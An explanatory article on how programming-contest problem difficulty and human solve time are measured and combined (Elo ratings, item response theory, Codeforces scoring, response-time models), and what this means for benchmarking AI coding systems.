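# Solve time and difficulty as measures of coding problems, and what they mean for benchmarking AI programmers

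## What do difficulty, solve time and complexity mean for a coding problem?

In competitive programming, contestants write programs to solve set problems within a time limit. The best-known student contest, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), gives each team about ten problems and five hours. Websites such as Codeforces run shorter rounds, often about two hours long, that anyone can register for. A computer marks every answer and many people attempt the same problems, so researchers also use contest problems to test how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems program. Contest organisers and AI researchers both need to know how hard a problem is. Difficulty has at least two parts: how few people can solve the problem, and how long those people take.

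### Contest problems and other programming work

A contest problem has a statement, a few public tests and a larger set of private ones. Each test pairs an input with the correct output. Contestants see the statement and the public tests. An automatic judge runs their program on the private tests, and the program solves the problem only if it passes all of them. *RefineRL* (2026), a paper on training AI systems for such contests, lists the six verdicts that judges commonly return: accepted, wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded, compile error and runtime error.

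*A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical Codeforces problem. The input is a list of up to 200,000 numbers, all of them 1 or −1 except at most one, which may lie anywhere between minus one billion and one billion. The program must print, in ascending order, every total that an unbroken stretch of the list can add up to. A list of 200,000 numbers has about twenty billion stretches, so a program that adds up each one runs out of time. A faster solution relies on the fact that adding a 1 or −1 to a stretch changes its total by one. The totals of stretches without the exception therefore fill an unbroken range, as do the totals of stretches that contain it, so the program only needs to find the lowest and highest total in each group.

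How reliably "accepted" means that a program is correct depends on the quality of the private tests. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert testers at Codeforces write inputs meant to break every wrong or slow program they can think of. Other users can then submit inputs to try to break programs that have passed, and the site adds the successful ones to the final test set.

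Most paid programming is software engineering, where a task usually starts with an existing codebase, perhaps hundreds of files written by other people, and a short report of something that does not work. The programmer has to find the relevant code before changing it, and the report may not make clear what a correct change would be. SWE-bench, a widely used AI benchmark, takes its tasks from real issues of this kind on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Zheng and colleagues describe it as a test of code maintenance more than of algorithm design. By contrast, a contest problem is small and fully specified, with no existing codebase to learn, so a newcomer can start it right away. This makes both success and solve time much easier to compare across people.

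### Language models, agents and pass@1

A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to continue any text it is given. When that text is a problem statement and a request for code, the model writes a program. A coding agent is a language model in a loop where it can run or submit its program, read the result and try again.

The usual score for a model is pass@1, the share of problems it solves on the first attempt. Letting the model revise its program after feedback can greatly increase the number it solves. Tabassum and colleagues had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, write programs for 367 contest problems and submit them to the live Codeforces judge. The judge accepted 39 of the first submissions, a pass@1 of about 11%. After each failure, a second model criticised the program and GPT-5 revised it, up to three times, which raised the total solved to between 85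 and 90, depending on the critic. A report of a pass rate therefore needs to state how many attempts the model had and what feedback it received between them, as well as how hard the problems were.

### The puzzle and the simulation

Imagine a contest that sets two problems.

The first, the puzzle, takes four lines to state. A row holds up to 200,000 red, green and blue tokens. A move replaces two neighbouring tokens of different colours with one token of the third colour. The task is to find the smallest number of tokens that can remain. There are far too many sequences of moves to try, but every move lowers two of the colour counts by one and raises the third by one, so all three counts switch between odd and even together. A row of a single colour allows no moves. Otherwise, if the counts start out all odd or all even, they can never reach one, zero and zero, so the best possible result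 is two tokens. In every other case, one token can remain. The program only has to count the tokens of each colour and make a few comparisons. A contestant may finish in ten minutes or be stuck for two hours, depending on whether they notice the pattern of odd and even counts.

The second problem, the simulation, is two pages long. It describes a car park with several levels, season passes, lost tickets, evening rates, a grace period on exit and thirty other rules. The task is to calculate the day's takings from a log of arrivals and departures. A second-year student would find each rule easy, but the program takes a few hundred lines, and one mistake in handling the grace period makes it fail a private test.

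Real contests contain problems near both ends. *The Reason You are Bad at Codeforces* (2024), a blog post on contest skills, contrasts problems whose code is long but not tricky with problems like one rated 3000, near the top of the site's scale, whose solution takes thirty lines of trivial code. *What Makes a Problem Hard?*, an essay by a contestant, describes solving as a walk through a graph from the statement to the solution, where each step is an observation and each fork is a choice of approach. The number of forks measures how easily a solver goes astray, and the length of the path measures how many steps the solution needs. In these terms, the puzzle has a short path with many forks at the start, while the simulation has a long path with hardly any forks, and most of the work is writing the code correctly.

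A problem's *difficulty* is how able a solver must be to have a given chance of solving it. The puzzle is more difficult than the simulation if average contestants fail it more often, which seems likely. *Solve time* is how long a person takes to get from first reading the problem to a correct solution, and the simulation takes longer. Solve time depends on the person as well as the problem, since some people think and type faster than others. The problem's contribution is its *time intensity*, which is how long it takes a solver of a given speed. Some AI evaluations grade tasks by human solve time and summarize a system by its *time horizon*, the human solve time of tasks that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

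*Complexity* here means a problem's difficulty and solve time taken together. In computer science the word more often refers to an algorithm's running time, or how the number of computing steps grows with the size of the input. The judge's time limit tests that kind of complexity. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), for instance, allows each program five seconds per test and treats an overrun as a sign of an inefficient algorithm. A program's running time implies little about how long a person took to write it. The puzzle's program finishes almost instantly, whether its author needed ten minutes or two hours.

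### Task features and observed difficulty

Education researchers distinguish two kinds of measures for exercises, and the distinction is useful for contest problems too. In *Complexity and Difficulty of Items in Learning Systems*, Pelánek, Effenberger and Čechák use "complexity" for measures based only on the text of an exercise and its solution, such as statement length, lines of code and number of programming concepts. Measures based only on the record of what students did with the exercise, such as failure rate and median response time, come under "difficulty", which therefore covers time as well as failure. They prefer the median to the mean because a few very slow students can dominate the mean. "Task features" is a safer name for the first kind, since "complexity" already has two other meanings.

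Task features can be measured without finding solvers, but they predict the difficulty of beginners' programming exercises only moderately well. Effenberger, Čechák and Pelánek, in *Difficulty and Complexity of Introductory Programming Problems*, ranked the problems in four sets of exercises by features of the model solution and by observed difficulty. They measured observed difficulty by averaging the rankings by solving time, attempts and failure rate. The rank correlation with observed difficulty was 0.50 to 0.59 for lines of code and 0.53 to 0.83 for number of concepts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. All of these correlations were lower within groups of problems on a similar topic, where a teacher would most want help with ordering, and one fell to 0.29. Difficulty should be even harder to predict from such features for contest problems, because a line count would rank the token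 puzzle among the easiest.

The weakness of observed difficulty is that it depends on who attempts the problem. Pelánek and colleagues compare two exercises from a Python course. Students took a median of 144 seconds on Multiples and 140 seconds on Nonzero product, although the second needs more programming constructs and the idea of building up a result step by step. Most students met Multiples as their first problem, whereas most of those who reached Nonzero product had already seen at least 17 others. The medians are close because more practised students were doing the harder exercise. Visitors who click on the first problem of a level, look around and leave similarly distort failure rates.

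A problem's *intrinsic difficulty* usually means how hard it is in itself, regardless of who tries it. Neither kind of measure supplies this, and it can't be observed directly. We can only observe whether a particular person, with particular training, solved the problem on a particular day. Inferring a property of the problem from many such attempts requires a model of how ability and difficulty together produce success, and the estimate is only as good as the model. Researchers on learning face the same situation with "intrinsic cognitive load", the mental effort that a task itself demands. They have mostly asked students to report it, but critics object that such reports are subjective. *Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load* (Cai, Gorgun and Demmans Epp, 2025) instead used difficulty values that a statistical model had inferred from students' answers, and found them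 consistent with theories of cognitive load. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the values measure intrinsic cognitive load.

There may also be no single number for a problem's difficulty. *What Makes a Problem Hard?* argues that contestants disagree about difficulty because they have practised different skills, so each of them faces a different graph. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues note that what they call knowledge-heavy problems become far easier for a contestant who arrives with the right ready-made code. If two equally strong contestants would rank the same problems in different orders, then a single difficulty is an average over solvers. That average may still be useful for the people it came from, but it may not carry over to a very different kind of solver, such as a language model.

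### The Elo scale

The model that programming contests rely on comes from chess. Arpad Elo devised a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings fixes the odds between them. Codeforces ranks its contestants on a scale that its founder, MikeMirzayanov, described as very close to Elo's. To rate problems, one puts the problem in the opponent's chair: the contestant "wins" by solving it. If *d* is the problem's rating and *r* the solver's, then

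P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

When the two ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance is 1/2. When the solver is rated 400 points below the problem, the chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. Each further 400 points divides the odds of success by ten. The chance depends only on the gap between the ratings, so adding 100 points to every solver and problem would not change it.

Suppose the puzzle is rated 2000 and the simulation 1400. A contestant rated 1600 then has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle and a 76% chance of solving the simulation. Zheng and colleagues placed a rating of 1442 within the top 18% of human contestants and 2116 within the top 1.5%. More than 99.9% of participants fail to solve problems rated above 3000.

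A *difficulty rating* is a value of *d* that a site infers from who solved the problem in a contest. When MikeMirzayanov added these ratings to Codeforces in 2018, he explained them in terms of the chance of solving a problem during a typical round, so they depend partly on how much time contestants have. Some contestants who fail the car park will have understood every rule but run out of time. Their failures raise its difficulty rating, just as the failures of contestants who miss the insight raise the puzzle's.

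The formula also shows why pass@1 alone can mislead. Zheng and colleagues treated each AI model as another contestant. They held the problems' ratings fixed and found the value of *r* that best explained which submissions the judge accepted, with a mild prior assumption about where ratings tend to lie. One OpenAI model from 2025, o4-mini-high, solved 75% of the problems on "two pointers", a simple technique for scanning a list, but only 37% of those on segment trees, a more advanced data structure. The two-pointer problems had an average rating of 1777, compared with 2629 for the segment tree problems. After accounting for this difference, the model's rating was 1923 for two pointers and 2495 for segment trees, so it was much stronger on segment trees even though it solved a smaller share of those problems.

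### Item response theory

The Elo formula is a special case of item response theory, a family of models that psychologists developed for examinations. The data are a table with a row for each person and a column for each question, or item, and each cell records success or failure. The model gives every person an ability θ and every item a difficulty *b*, and sets the chance of success at 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. An item that half of a strong group solved is therefore rated harder than one that half of a weak group solved, even though their failure rates are equal. If *a* is the same for every item, the model is the Elo formula in different units, with one unit of θ equal to about 174 Elo points. Letting *a* vary between items adds a second property, discrimination, which is how sharply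 the chance of success rises with ability. The Codeforces user greateric proposed a similar index to identify "hit or miss" problems, where rating predicts success poorly. The token puzzle could well be one, since even a strong contestant may overlook the point about odd and even.

Crichton and Krishnamurthi (2024), in *Profiling Programming Language Learning*, applied the method to quizzes in a textbook on the programming language Rust, using more than 1.1 million answers from over 62,000 readers. Questions that asked whether a program would compile often discriminated poorly, while questions about the underlying concepts did better. In simulations with fewer readers, about 100 were enough to estimate most question characteristics fairly accurately, but estimating discrimination took more. The standard models assume that a person's answer to one item doesn't affect their answer to the next.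 That assumption fails in the Python course, because students who reach Nonzero product have learned from the problems before it.

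## How do programming-contest sites rate the difficulty of a problem?

A contest site already has ratings for most of its contestants from earlier rounds, so it can hold those fixed and solve for the problem's rating. *Rating the Difficulty of Codeforces Problems* (2016), by the Codeforces users chenmark and yj12, described a way to do this before the site had official difficulty ratings. At the time, people looking for practice problems often sorted the archive by number of solvers, which depends on how recent a contest is and what time of day it took place. Others went by a problem's position in the contest, although the third problem of one round can be much harder than the third of the next.

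### From a count of solvers to a rating

chenmark and yj12 define a problem's rating as the rating of an imaginary contestant whose expected rank equals the number of people who solved the problem. In terms of the Elo formula, the first step is to pick a trial rating *d* and work out each contestant's chance of solving a problem with that rating. The sum of these chances is the expected number of solvers. The second step is to adjust *d* until the expected number equals the observed number *S*:

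Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((d − rᵢ)/400)) = S

Here *rᵢ* is the rating of contestant *i*, and the sum runs over everyone in the contest.

Suppose that 100 contestants rated 1600 and 100 rated 2000 take part, and 59 of the 200 solve a certain problem. Three trial ratings give these expected numbers of solvers:

| Trial rating | Solvers among the 1600s | Solvers among the 2000s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 24 | 76 | 100 |
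| 2000 | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| 2200 | 3 | 24 | 27 |

The expected number of solvers falls as the problem's trial rating rises, so only one rating can match the actual number. For ten contestants all rated 2000, chenmark and yj12 rate a problem 2000 if five solve it, 1852 if seven do, and 1618 if nine do.

The equation takes into account how many contestants solved the problem, but not which ones. If all 59 solvers came from the weaker group, the problem would still get a rating of 2000. When the Elo formula holds, the same value of *d* also makes the whole record of successes and failures most probable, so knowing who the solvers were would not change the estimate. The formula may fit badly for a hit-or-miss problem like the token puzzle, and the rating alone would not show this.

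The equation has no solution when everyone solves the problem or when nobody does, so chenmark and yj12 assign a rating of 0 in the first case and 5000 in the second. The estimate is also fragile when a problem has only a few solvers, because one more contestant solving it can change the rating a lot. In the field of 200 above, going from one solver to two would lower the rating by about 120, from roughly 2815 to 2693, while a sixtieth solver would lower it by only about five points.

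### The official Codeforces ratings

MikeMirzayanov calculated the official ratings for the whole archive at once. In his 2018 announcement, he gave a contestant a 0.75 chance of solving a problem rated 200 points below the contestant's own rating, and a 0.9 chance of solving one rated 400 points below. These chances are close to the Elo formula's values. The site shows the ratings in steps of 100.

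The announcement did not explain how he calculated them. Users asked for the algorithm then, and again under his 2020 post about revising the ratings. The official method must differ somewhat from the 2016 proposal, because some problems were rated above others that fewer people had solved. One user wrote under the 2020 post that a problem with one solver was rated 3400, while another in the same round with two solvers was rated 3600. A second user found a problem with 100 official solvers rated above one with 34. MikeMirzayanov replied to the first complaint by limiting all ratings to the range from 800 to 3500, which put both of those problems at 3500. He added that he didn't think the ratings were very reliable for extremely easy or hard problems.

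The revision also gives some idea of how much a problem's rating depends on the choice of formula. According to users who commented on it, problem 887F was rated 2800 before the change, dropped to 1600, and rose to 2500 after a further adjustment. The contest results had not changed. Most ratings stayed the same in the revision, but a difference of several hundred points for one problem is a reason not to read too much into any single rating.

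AI researchers nevertheless use these numbers widely. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026), for example, takes each problem's official rating as given when it rates language models. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instead makes its own estimates of the difficulty of Codeforces problems from contestants' submissions and ratings. It uses Glicko-2, an extension of Elo's system that allows for changes in ability over time and gives each estimate a margin of uncertainty. When the official ratings first appeared, a Codeforces user suggested adding such a margin to distinguish problems with plenty of evidence from those with little.

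### AtCoder Problems and LeetCode

Many contestants on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, use difficulty estimates from an unofficial website called AtCoder Problems. Like Codeforces, AtCoder Problems defines a problem's difficulty as the rating at which a contestant has a 50% chance of solving it, but it uses contestants' internal ratings, before AtCoder adjusts them for display. It marks problems that predate AtCoder's rating system with a test-tube symbol because their estimates come from a cruder method. It separately estimates how long a contestant would take to solve a problem.

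Codeforces gives no problem a rating below 800, whereas AtCoder Problems compresses every value below 400 so that it stays positive. According to a browser script shared on Greasy Fork that reproduces the code, a difficulty *D* below 400 becomes 400/e^(1 − D/400), so 0 becomes 147 and −400 becomes 54. This shrinks a gap of 400 points to 93, so putting these displayed values into the Elo formula gives the wrong odds. Even without this adjustment, 1600 on AtCoder need not mean the same as 1600 on Codeforces, because each scale depends on the people who compete there.

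LeetCode, which many people use to prepare for job interviews, labels its problems easy, medium or hard. These labels are enough for someone choosing an exercise, but they don't show how far apart two hard problems are. Users have also calculated numerical ratings from the site's contest results, but only for problems that appeared in a contest. Ding and colleagues point out that LiveCodeBench, an AI benchmark that collects problems from several contest sites, has difficulty ratings for only some of its problems, that some of those ratings are just categories, and that nobody has put the different sites' ratings on a common scale.

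### Why a fast solution and a slow one count the same

Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions. Under its official rules, a problem that starts at *X* points loses *X*/250 points every minute. Each earlier submission for the same problem deducts another 50 points, unless it failed to compile or failed the first test. A contestant who solves the problem always gets at least 30% of *X*.

This rate applies to a standard round of two hours. In longer rounds the points fall more slowly, according to a 2024 guide by the user djm03178, who gives the formula for a round that lasts *L* minutes:

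points = max(0.3X, X − ⌊120·X·t/(250·L)⌋ − 50w)

Here *t* is the minute when the problem is solved, *w* is the number of earlier wrong submissions, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With *L* = 120, the formula reduces to the official rule. In *Codeforces contests problem evaluation format*, Temirulan (2020) was puzzled that a 3000-point problem lost 8 points a minute instead of 12, and a 4000-point problem lost 10.67 instead of 16. The formula gives those lower rates for a three-hour round.

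ICPC contests use time only to break ties. The rules of Kattis' *ICPC Training Contest* (2025) rank teams by the number of problems solved, then by lowest total penalty. Each solved problem adds to the penalty the minute of the correct submission, plus 20 minutes for every rejected submission before it. Codeforces uses a version of this system in its Educational rounds and in the rounds for its two weakest divisions, with 10 minutes for a rejected submission instead of 20.

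Suppose the token puzzle is worth 1000 points in a two-hour round. One contestant solves it after 10 minutes and gets 960 points. Another notices the pattern of odd and even counts only near the end, submits a correct program after 119 minutes and gets 524. A third has the right idea but needs two minutes more than the round allows. A fourth never finds the idea. The rating calculation counts the first two as solvers and the other two as non-solvers. The puzzle's rating would be the same whether every solver finished in the first ten minutes or the last ten.

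Time therefore affects a problem's rating only indirectly. A solution not finished before the round ends counts as a failure. Fast contestants also place higher and so earn higher ratings, which are then used to calculate the difficulty of later problems. Solve time still can't be inferred from a difficulty rating, since a problem rated 2000 may have taken its solvers 15 minutes or 90.

### Problems that contestants never tried

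The scoring rules also influence which problems people attempt. djm03178 advises contestants to work in decreasing order of points per minute of expected effort, which usually means starting with the easiest problem and moving up. Contestants have only the remaining time for the later problems, and many never open them. A simple count of solvers doesn't distinguish these contestants from those who tried a problem and failed. chenmark and yj12 listed this as a shortcoming of their own method.

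The best evidence that skipping problems affected official ratings comes from MikeMirzayanov, who runs the calculation. Codeforces sorts most rounds into divisions, from Div. 1 for the strongest contestants to Div. 4 for beginners. Stronger contestants may enter the lower divisions unofficially, without any effect on their own ratings. He found that they often skipped the hard problems in Div. 3 rounds, and that the calculation counted this as failure by a highly rated contestant, which raised the problems' ratings. He changed the formulas rather than leave out all unofficial contestants, whose results sometimes give a better estimate for hard problems. Most of the ratings that changed went down.

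Users have reported many individual problems whose ratings they think are wrong, though these reports rest on their own judgement of difficulty. One commenter on the 2018 announcement thought that a problem from a regional ICPC contest deserved about 1500 instead of its official 2500, because hardly any team had bothered to read its long statement. According to the commenter, this happens when the top teams each happen to pick a different problem of medium difficulty and the weaker teams see those solves on the scoreboard and follow, leaving an easy problem untouched until late in the contest. Another user replied that recognising an easy problem is part of solving it. That is fair for a contest, but it makes the rating a poor guide for anyone who receives the problem on its own, as an AI system in a benchmark usually does.

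Counting solves from after the contest would replace one bias with another that is harder to measure. Users discussing the 2020 revision brought up problem 757G, which nobody had solved during its round but about 130 people solved later. It was rated 3700 at the time, and one user thought it should be below 2800. Others objected that people who practise can copy the idea from the published solution, and that some problems become famous through tutorials. Their view is more convincing, because a solve in practice has no time limit and may not be the solver's own work.

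The 2016 calculation did not count people who solved nothing as participants. As chenmark and yj12 noted, this lowers the ratings, especially when the first problem is hard, because many of the failures on it are missing from the data.

Some surprising ratings are not errors of this kind. The user solimm4sks asked why problem 518A, the opening problem of a Div. 2 round, had a rating of 1600. Another user replied that only 795 of the 3044 official participants had solved it, probably because most of the others overlooked a special case. During a standard round the judge runs only some of the tests, so a contestant may learn of such a mistake only after the round. The problem may need no advanced idea, but about three quarters of the contestants failed it, and the rating is meant to reflect that.

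### Divisions, long rounds and teams

Div. 1 and Div. 2 rounds often take place at the same time and share some problems, so chenmark and yj12 calculated a separate rating for each shared problem from each division's results. The two sets of ratings were closely correlated, but the Div. 1 ratings tended to be lower. One likely reason is that a shared problem comes later in the Div. 2 contest, when people have less time left. This comparison tests the 2016 formula, not the official one.

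One user's experience with the official ratings also supports this. Wielomian needed about 15 minutes for a problem rated 1900 from a Div. 3 round, 30 minutes for one from Div. 2, and up to 50 for one from Div. 1. The suggested explanation is that such a problem comes near the end of a Div. 3 round, when a strong contestant may have about 40 minutes left, whereas a Div. 1 contestant can start on it straight away with the full two hours. Wielomian recalled these times from memory and mentions that expecting a nasty trick in Div. 1 problems may have made them seem harder. Several people who replied had the same impression about Div. 3, and the corrections they suggested were mostly between 100 and 200 points.

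The evidence about long rounds and team contests is weaker. More time should let more people finish, which would lower a problem's rating without making it easier. An ICPC team has three members and five hours, so the effect should be larger there. A commenter on Wielomian's post cited a team contest problem that was rated 2400 even though only eight teams solved it and several contestants with the site's highest title failed to. But the neglected ICPC problem with the long statement seemed overrated by about 1000 points. Until someone compares the same problems in team and individual contests, we can't tell whether a particular team problem is rated too high or too low.

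Divisions also affect how many solvers a problem's rating is based on. djm03178 reported that in one Div. 2 round in 2024, fewer than 1% of official participants solved any problem in the harder half. Ratings for such problems depend on a few successful solvers, or on stronger contestants who entered unofficially.

### Cheating with AI

Since September 2024, Codeforces rules have forbidden contestants in rated rounds from asking an AI system to solve a problem or repair a rejected program. Contestants may still use AI to translate the problem statement and complete minor pieces of code. The site still looks for cheating mainly by finding contestants whose programs match. This is unlikely to catch someone who takes only the idea from a language model and writes the program by hand.

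When an AI system's solve is counted as a human's, the problem seems easier for people than it is. Such solves can also change which problems honest contestants attempt. Um_nik, who coordinated Codeforces Global Round 29 in 2025, wrote that problem G, worth 4500 points, had more solves during the round than problem F, worth 3000. Many participants saw this, skipped F and spent their time on G, which was in fact very hard for a human. The site later removed many of the suspicious results. Removing them can correct the number of solves for G, but it can't recover the solutions to F that honest contestants would have written. If the calculation treats those contestants as having failed F, its rating comes out too high.

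Nobody has published a reliable figure for how common AI cheating is. After the last Codeforces round of 2025, ink65536 moved up from place 3141 to 3017 as other contestants were removed, and concluded that about 4% of the leading contestants had used AI. This estimate assumes that every removal was for AI use, and it misses anyone the site did not catch. chenhongrui reported that seven of the top ten in one Div. 2 round had been identified as cheaters. In *I guess cheaters are now affecting the top 10 of div 1s*, from March 2026, 123gjweq2 (2026) suspected cheating at the top of Div. 1 too and feared that contestants' ratings would soon be almost meaningless. These are users' posts, which tend to describe the worst rounds. Cheating can also affect problem ratings, because every estimate of difficulty starts from contestants' ratings. If a cheater with an inflated rating later fails a problem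 without cheating, that problem will seem harder than it is.

AI may also have changed which problems appear in contests. Language models' ratings had fallen on newer contests, and Zheng and colleagues suggested that one reason might be that recent rounds include tasks aimed at the models' weaknesses. Um_nik denies that Codeforces has any rule about making problems resistant to AI, and says he has never rejected a problem for lacking that resistance. In the same discussion, another user said that some coordinators had rejected problems on those grounds a year or two earlier. If some did, two problems from different years could have the same rating for people but differ in difficulty for a language model.

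## What does human solve time add to difficulty, and how can the two be combined?

A problem's contest rating doesn't reflect how early in the round people solved it. Contest sites record the minute of every submission, so they could publish a typical solve time beside each rating. That time would be useful only if it varies among problems with similar ratings and can be separated from the speed of the people who solved them.

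### Reasons to count time

The psychometrician van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, compares 375 + 229 with 375 + 229 + 58 + 79. The second sum takes longer, but anyone who can add three-digit numbers can also add two-digit ones, so the sums are about equally difficult. For questions like these, he expects difficulty to depend mainly on the most demanding operation, and time intensity to depend on the total amount of processing. Contest problems can differ in the same way. Ten more routine rules would make the car park problem much longer, but with enough time nearly the same people would solve it.

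Solve time also varies among problems that everyone solves. If every contestant in a round solves two warm-up problems, both get the lowest rating on the scale, even if one takes three minutes and the other fifteen. Solve time doesn't help at the other end of the scale, where nobody solves the problem. We learn only that each contestant would have needed longer than they spent, if they could have solved it at all. This loss of information when the clock stops before a solver finishes is called *censoring*.

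Another advantage is that solve time is measured in the same unit everywhere. Each contest site has its own rating scale, and a bug report inside a company has no rating because no group of rated contestants has attempted it. Minutes also have a true zero, so an 80-minute problem takes four times as long as a 20-minute one. A problem rated 2000 is not twice as difficult as one rated 1000, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary.

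Finally, employers pay for programmers' time, so the cost of a task depends partly on its solve time and partly on the time spent on failed attempts. Suppose half of a firm's programmers can do a certain task, in an hour on average, and the other half give up after two hours. The firm assigns the task to one programmer after another until somebody succeeds. On average, an attempt takes 1.5 hours and the firm needs two attempts, so it should expect to pay for three hours of work, although the average solve time is one hour. The firm needs both the success rate and the average time per attempt to calculate this.

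### Objections to counting time

One objection is that a solve time depends on the person as much as the problem. Verbić and Tomić (2009), in *Test item response time and the response likelihood*, gave a physics test to 352 eighth-grade students in Serbia, with enough time for everyone to finish. Girls took an average of seven seconds longer than boys to give a correct answer. Solve time also depends on experience. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, bases most of the task lengths on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on the times of skilled professionals who are new to the particular task. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours, since someone who already knew the project might need much less.

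Difficulty ratings have the same weakness as solve times. Both can be corrected with a model that assigns one number to the person and another to the problem.

The time a person takes also depends on effort. When a test has no consequences, some students answer before they have read the question. Verbić and Tomić discouraged this by awarding a quarter of a point for each question left blank, and only 0.3% of responses took less than five seconds. Solve time avoids most of this problem because it is measured up to a correct solution, and a rushed guess rarely passes a judge's private tests.

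Solve time also mixes thinking with typing. An hour on the token puzzle is nearly all thinking, while an hour on the car park is mostly writing and checking code. The mixture matters less to an employer, who pays the same for either hour, than to someone who wants to know how much insight a problem demands or to compare people with AI systems. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, in large part because they look up fewer things and often write the code in one go. An hour of typing for a person may therefore be very little work for a language model. Difficulty ratings have the same problem, because slow typists who run out of time count as failures.

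METR requires each task to be a coherent unit that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces, so that a long task isn't just many short ones in a row. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. The car park falls somewhere in between. Two programmers could write the rules for season passes and evening rates separately, but someone has to decide what happens when a driver with a season pass loses a ticket in the evening.

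Even when tasks are coherent units, it's unclear why longer ones should be harder to complete. The philosopher Toby Ord treats a long task as a chain of short, equally difficult steps that must all succeed. A solver with a 1/2 chance of completing a one-hour task then has a 1/4 chance for two hours and 1/16 for four. Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, points out that a longer task is also more likely to contain one especially hard step. His model considers only the hardest step, and the odds of success halve each time the length doubles, so the chances for one, two and four hours are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5.

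Hilton accepts that both models are simplifications. Ord's doesn't allow for recovery from small mistakes, and Hilton's ignores failures on the easier steps. Ord replied that a series of steps of varying difficulty would be more natural, and he described his own model as a first approximation. Both models assume that long and short tasks are made of similar steps. The token puzzle doesn't fit this assumption because it has very few steps and one is hard to find.

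The last objection is that more time does not always help. Van der Linden reviews two earlier models that differ on this point. In Roskam's model, anyone's chance of solving any question approaches certainty as they spend longer on it. In Wang and Hanson's model, the chance levels off at a limit that depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. A limit seems more realistic for contest puzzles, because someone who has not noticed the pattern of odd and even counts after two hours may not notice it after ten.

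This objection is a good reason not to use solve time alone. If 90% of people who try a problem fail and the rest solve it in ten minutes, its median solve time makes it look easy. The other objections are mostly about what a solve time means and whom it applies to, and a model can account for some of them.

### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists have long distinguished between tests of speed and tests of power. According to van der Linden, Gulliksen defined the pure forms of both in 1950. A pure speed test has an unlimited supply of questions so easy that everyone answers them correctly. The examiner can count the questions a person answers in a fixed time or measure the time they take to answer a fixed number. A pure power test has a fixed set of questions of varying difficulty and no time limit, and the score is the number of correct answers.

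Thurstone had already tried to cover both difficulty and time in 1937. He imagined a surface that shows a person's chance of success at every combination of the two. He defined ability as the difficulty at which the person would have a 50% chance of success with unlimited time, and speed as the number of tasks completed per unit of time.

van der Linden argues that every real test measures a mixture of speed and power. On a speed test people sometimes make mistakes, and on a power test two people with equal scores may have taken very different amounts of time. A programming contest is clearly a mixture. A round made up of problems like the car park would be close to a speed test for strong contestants, whereas a round of token puzzles with a whole weekend to solve them would be close to a power test.

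### A model of solve time

van der Linden starts from the everyday definition of speed as the amount of work done divided by the time taken. Turned around, this means that time is the work a question requires divided by the person's speed. Taking logarithms changes the division into a subtraction, and a random term allows for variation from one occasion to the next:

ln *T* = β − τ + ε

Here *T* is the time, β is the question's time intensity, τ is the person's speed, and ε is normally distributed with an average of zero and a spread that may differ between questions. Van der Linden fixes the scale by setting the population's average speed to zero, so β is the population's average log time on the question.

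Logarithms suit this kind of data because times can't be negative and a few people usually take much longer than the rest. Jarušek and Pelánek give a more intuitive reason in *Analysis of a Simple Model of Problem Solving Times*. If Alice is slightly better than Bob, we expect her to need about 0.8 of his time on each problem, rather than 20 seconds less on every problem.

Suppose a problem has a time intensity of 3.0, meaning a median solve time of 20 minutes for a person of average speed. Someone who works twice as fast has a speed of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a median of 10 minutes. If ε has a standard deviation of 0.6, about two thirds of attempts by people of average speed take between 11 and 36 minutes. This range extends further above the median than below it, as expected for solve times.

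The equation separates the person from the problem only if people work at a fairly steady speed. Van der Linden and colleagues checked this with data from the Uniform CPA Exam, an American accounting exam that gives candidates the questions in random order. Candidates were slower at the start, but by no more than 1.3 seconds on average, on questions that took about a minute. This supports the model for short exam questions. In a two-hour contest, fatigue and the approaching deadline could have much larger effects.

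### Combining solve time with difficulty

*A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (van der Linden, 2005) combined the model of time with item response theory in a model with two levels. On the lower level, a person's ability and a question's difficulty determine the chance of a correct answer, while the person's speed and the question's time intensity determine the time taken. On the upper level, one distribution describes how ability and speed vary together among people, and another describes how difficulty and time intensity vary together among questions.

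The lower level assumes that, for a given person and question, the time taken gives no further information about whether the answer is right. This is compatible with the fact that a person who hurries usually makes more mistakes, because that trade-off describes one person changing speed. If each person keeps to a constant speed, the effect of that speed on accuracy is already part of the ability that the model estimates for them.

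Several examinations provide estimates of how the quantities are related, which van der Linden collected:

| Examination | Correlation of difficulty with time intensity | Correlation of ability with speed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic test for the US armed forces | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Uniform CPA Exam | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Quantitative section of the GMAT, a business school admission test | −0.33 | −0.25 |
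| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.51 | 0.25 |

Harder questions usually take longer, but even at the highest correlation, 0.65, difficulty accounts for only about 42% of the variance in time intensity. On the GMAT section, harder questions tended to take less time. These are the best figures available to support the claim that time adds information, but they come from exam questions, and contest problems could behave differently.

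Able people are not always fast, either. Van der Linden suggests that they manage their time better, speeding up when the limit is tight and slowing down when it's generous. If so, contestants' speed may depend on the length of the round and on how many points a site deducts per minute.

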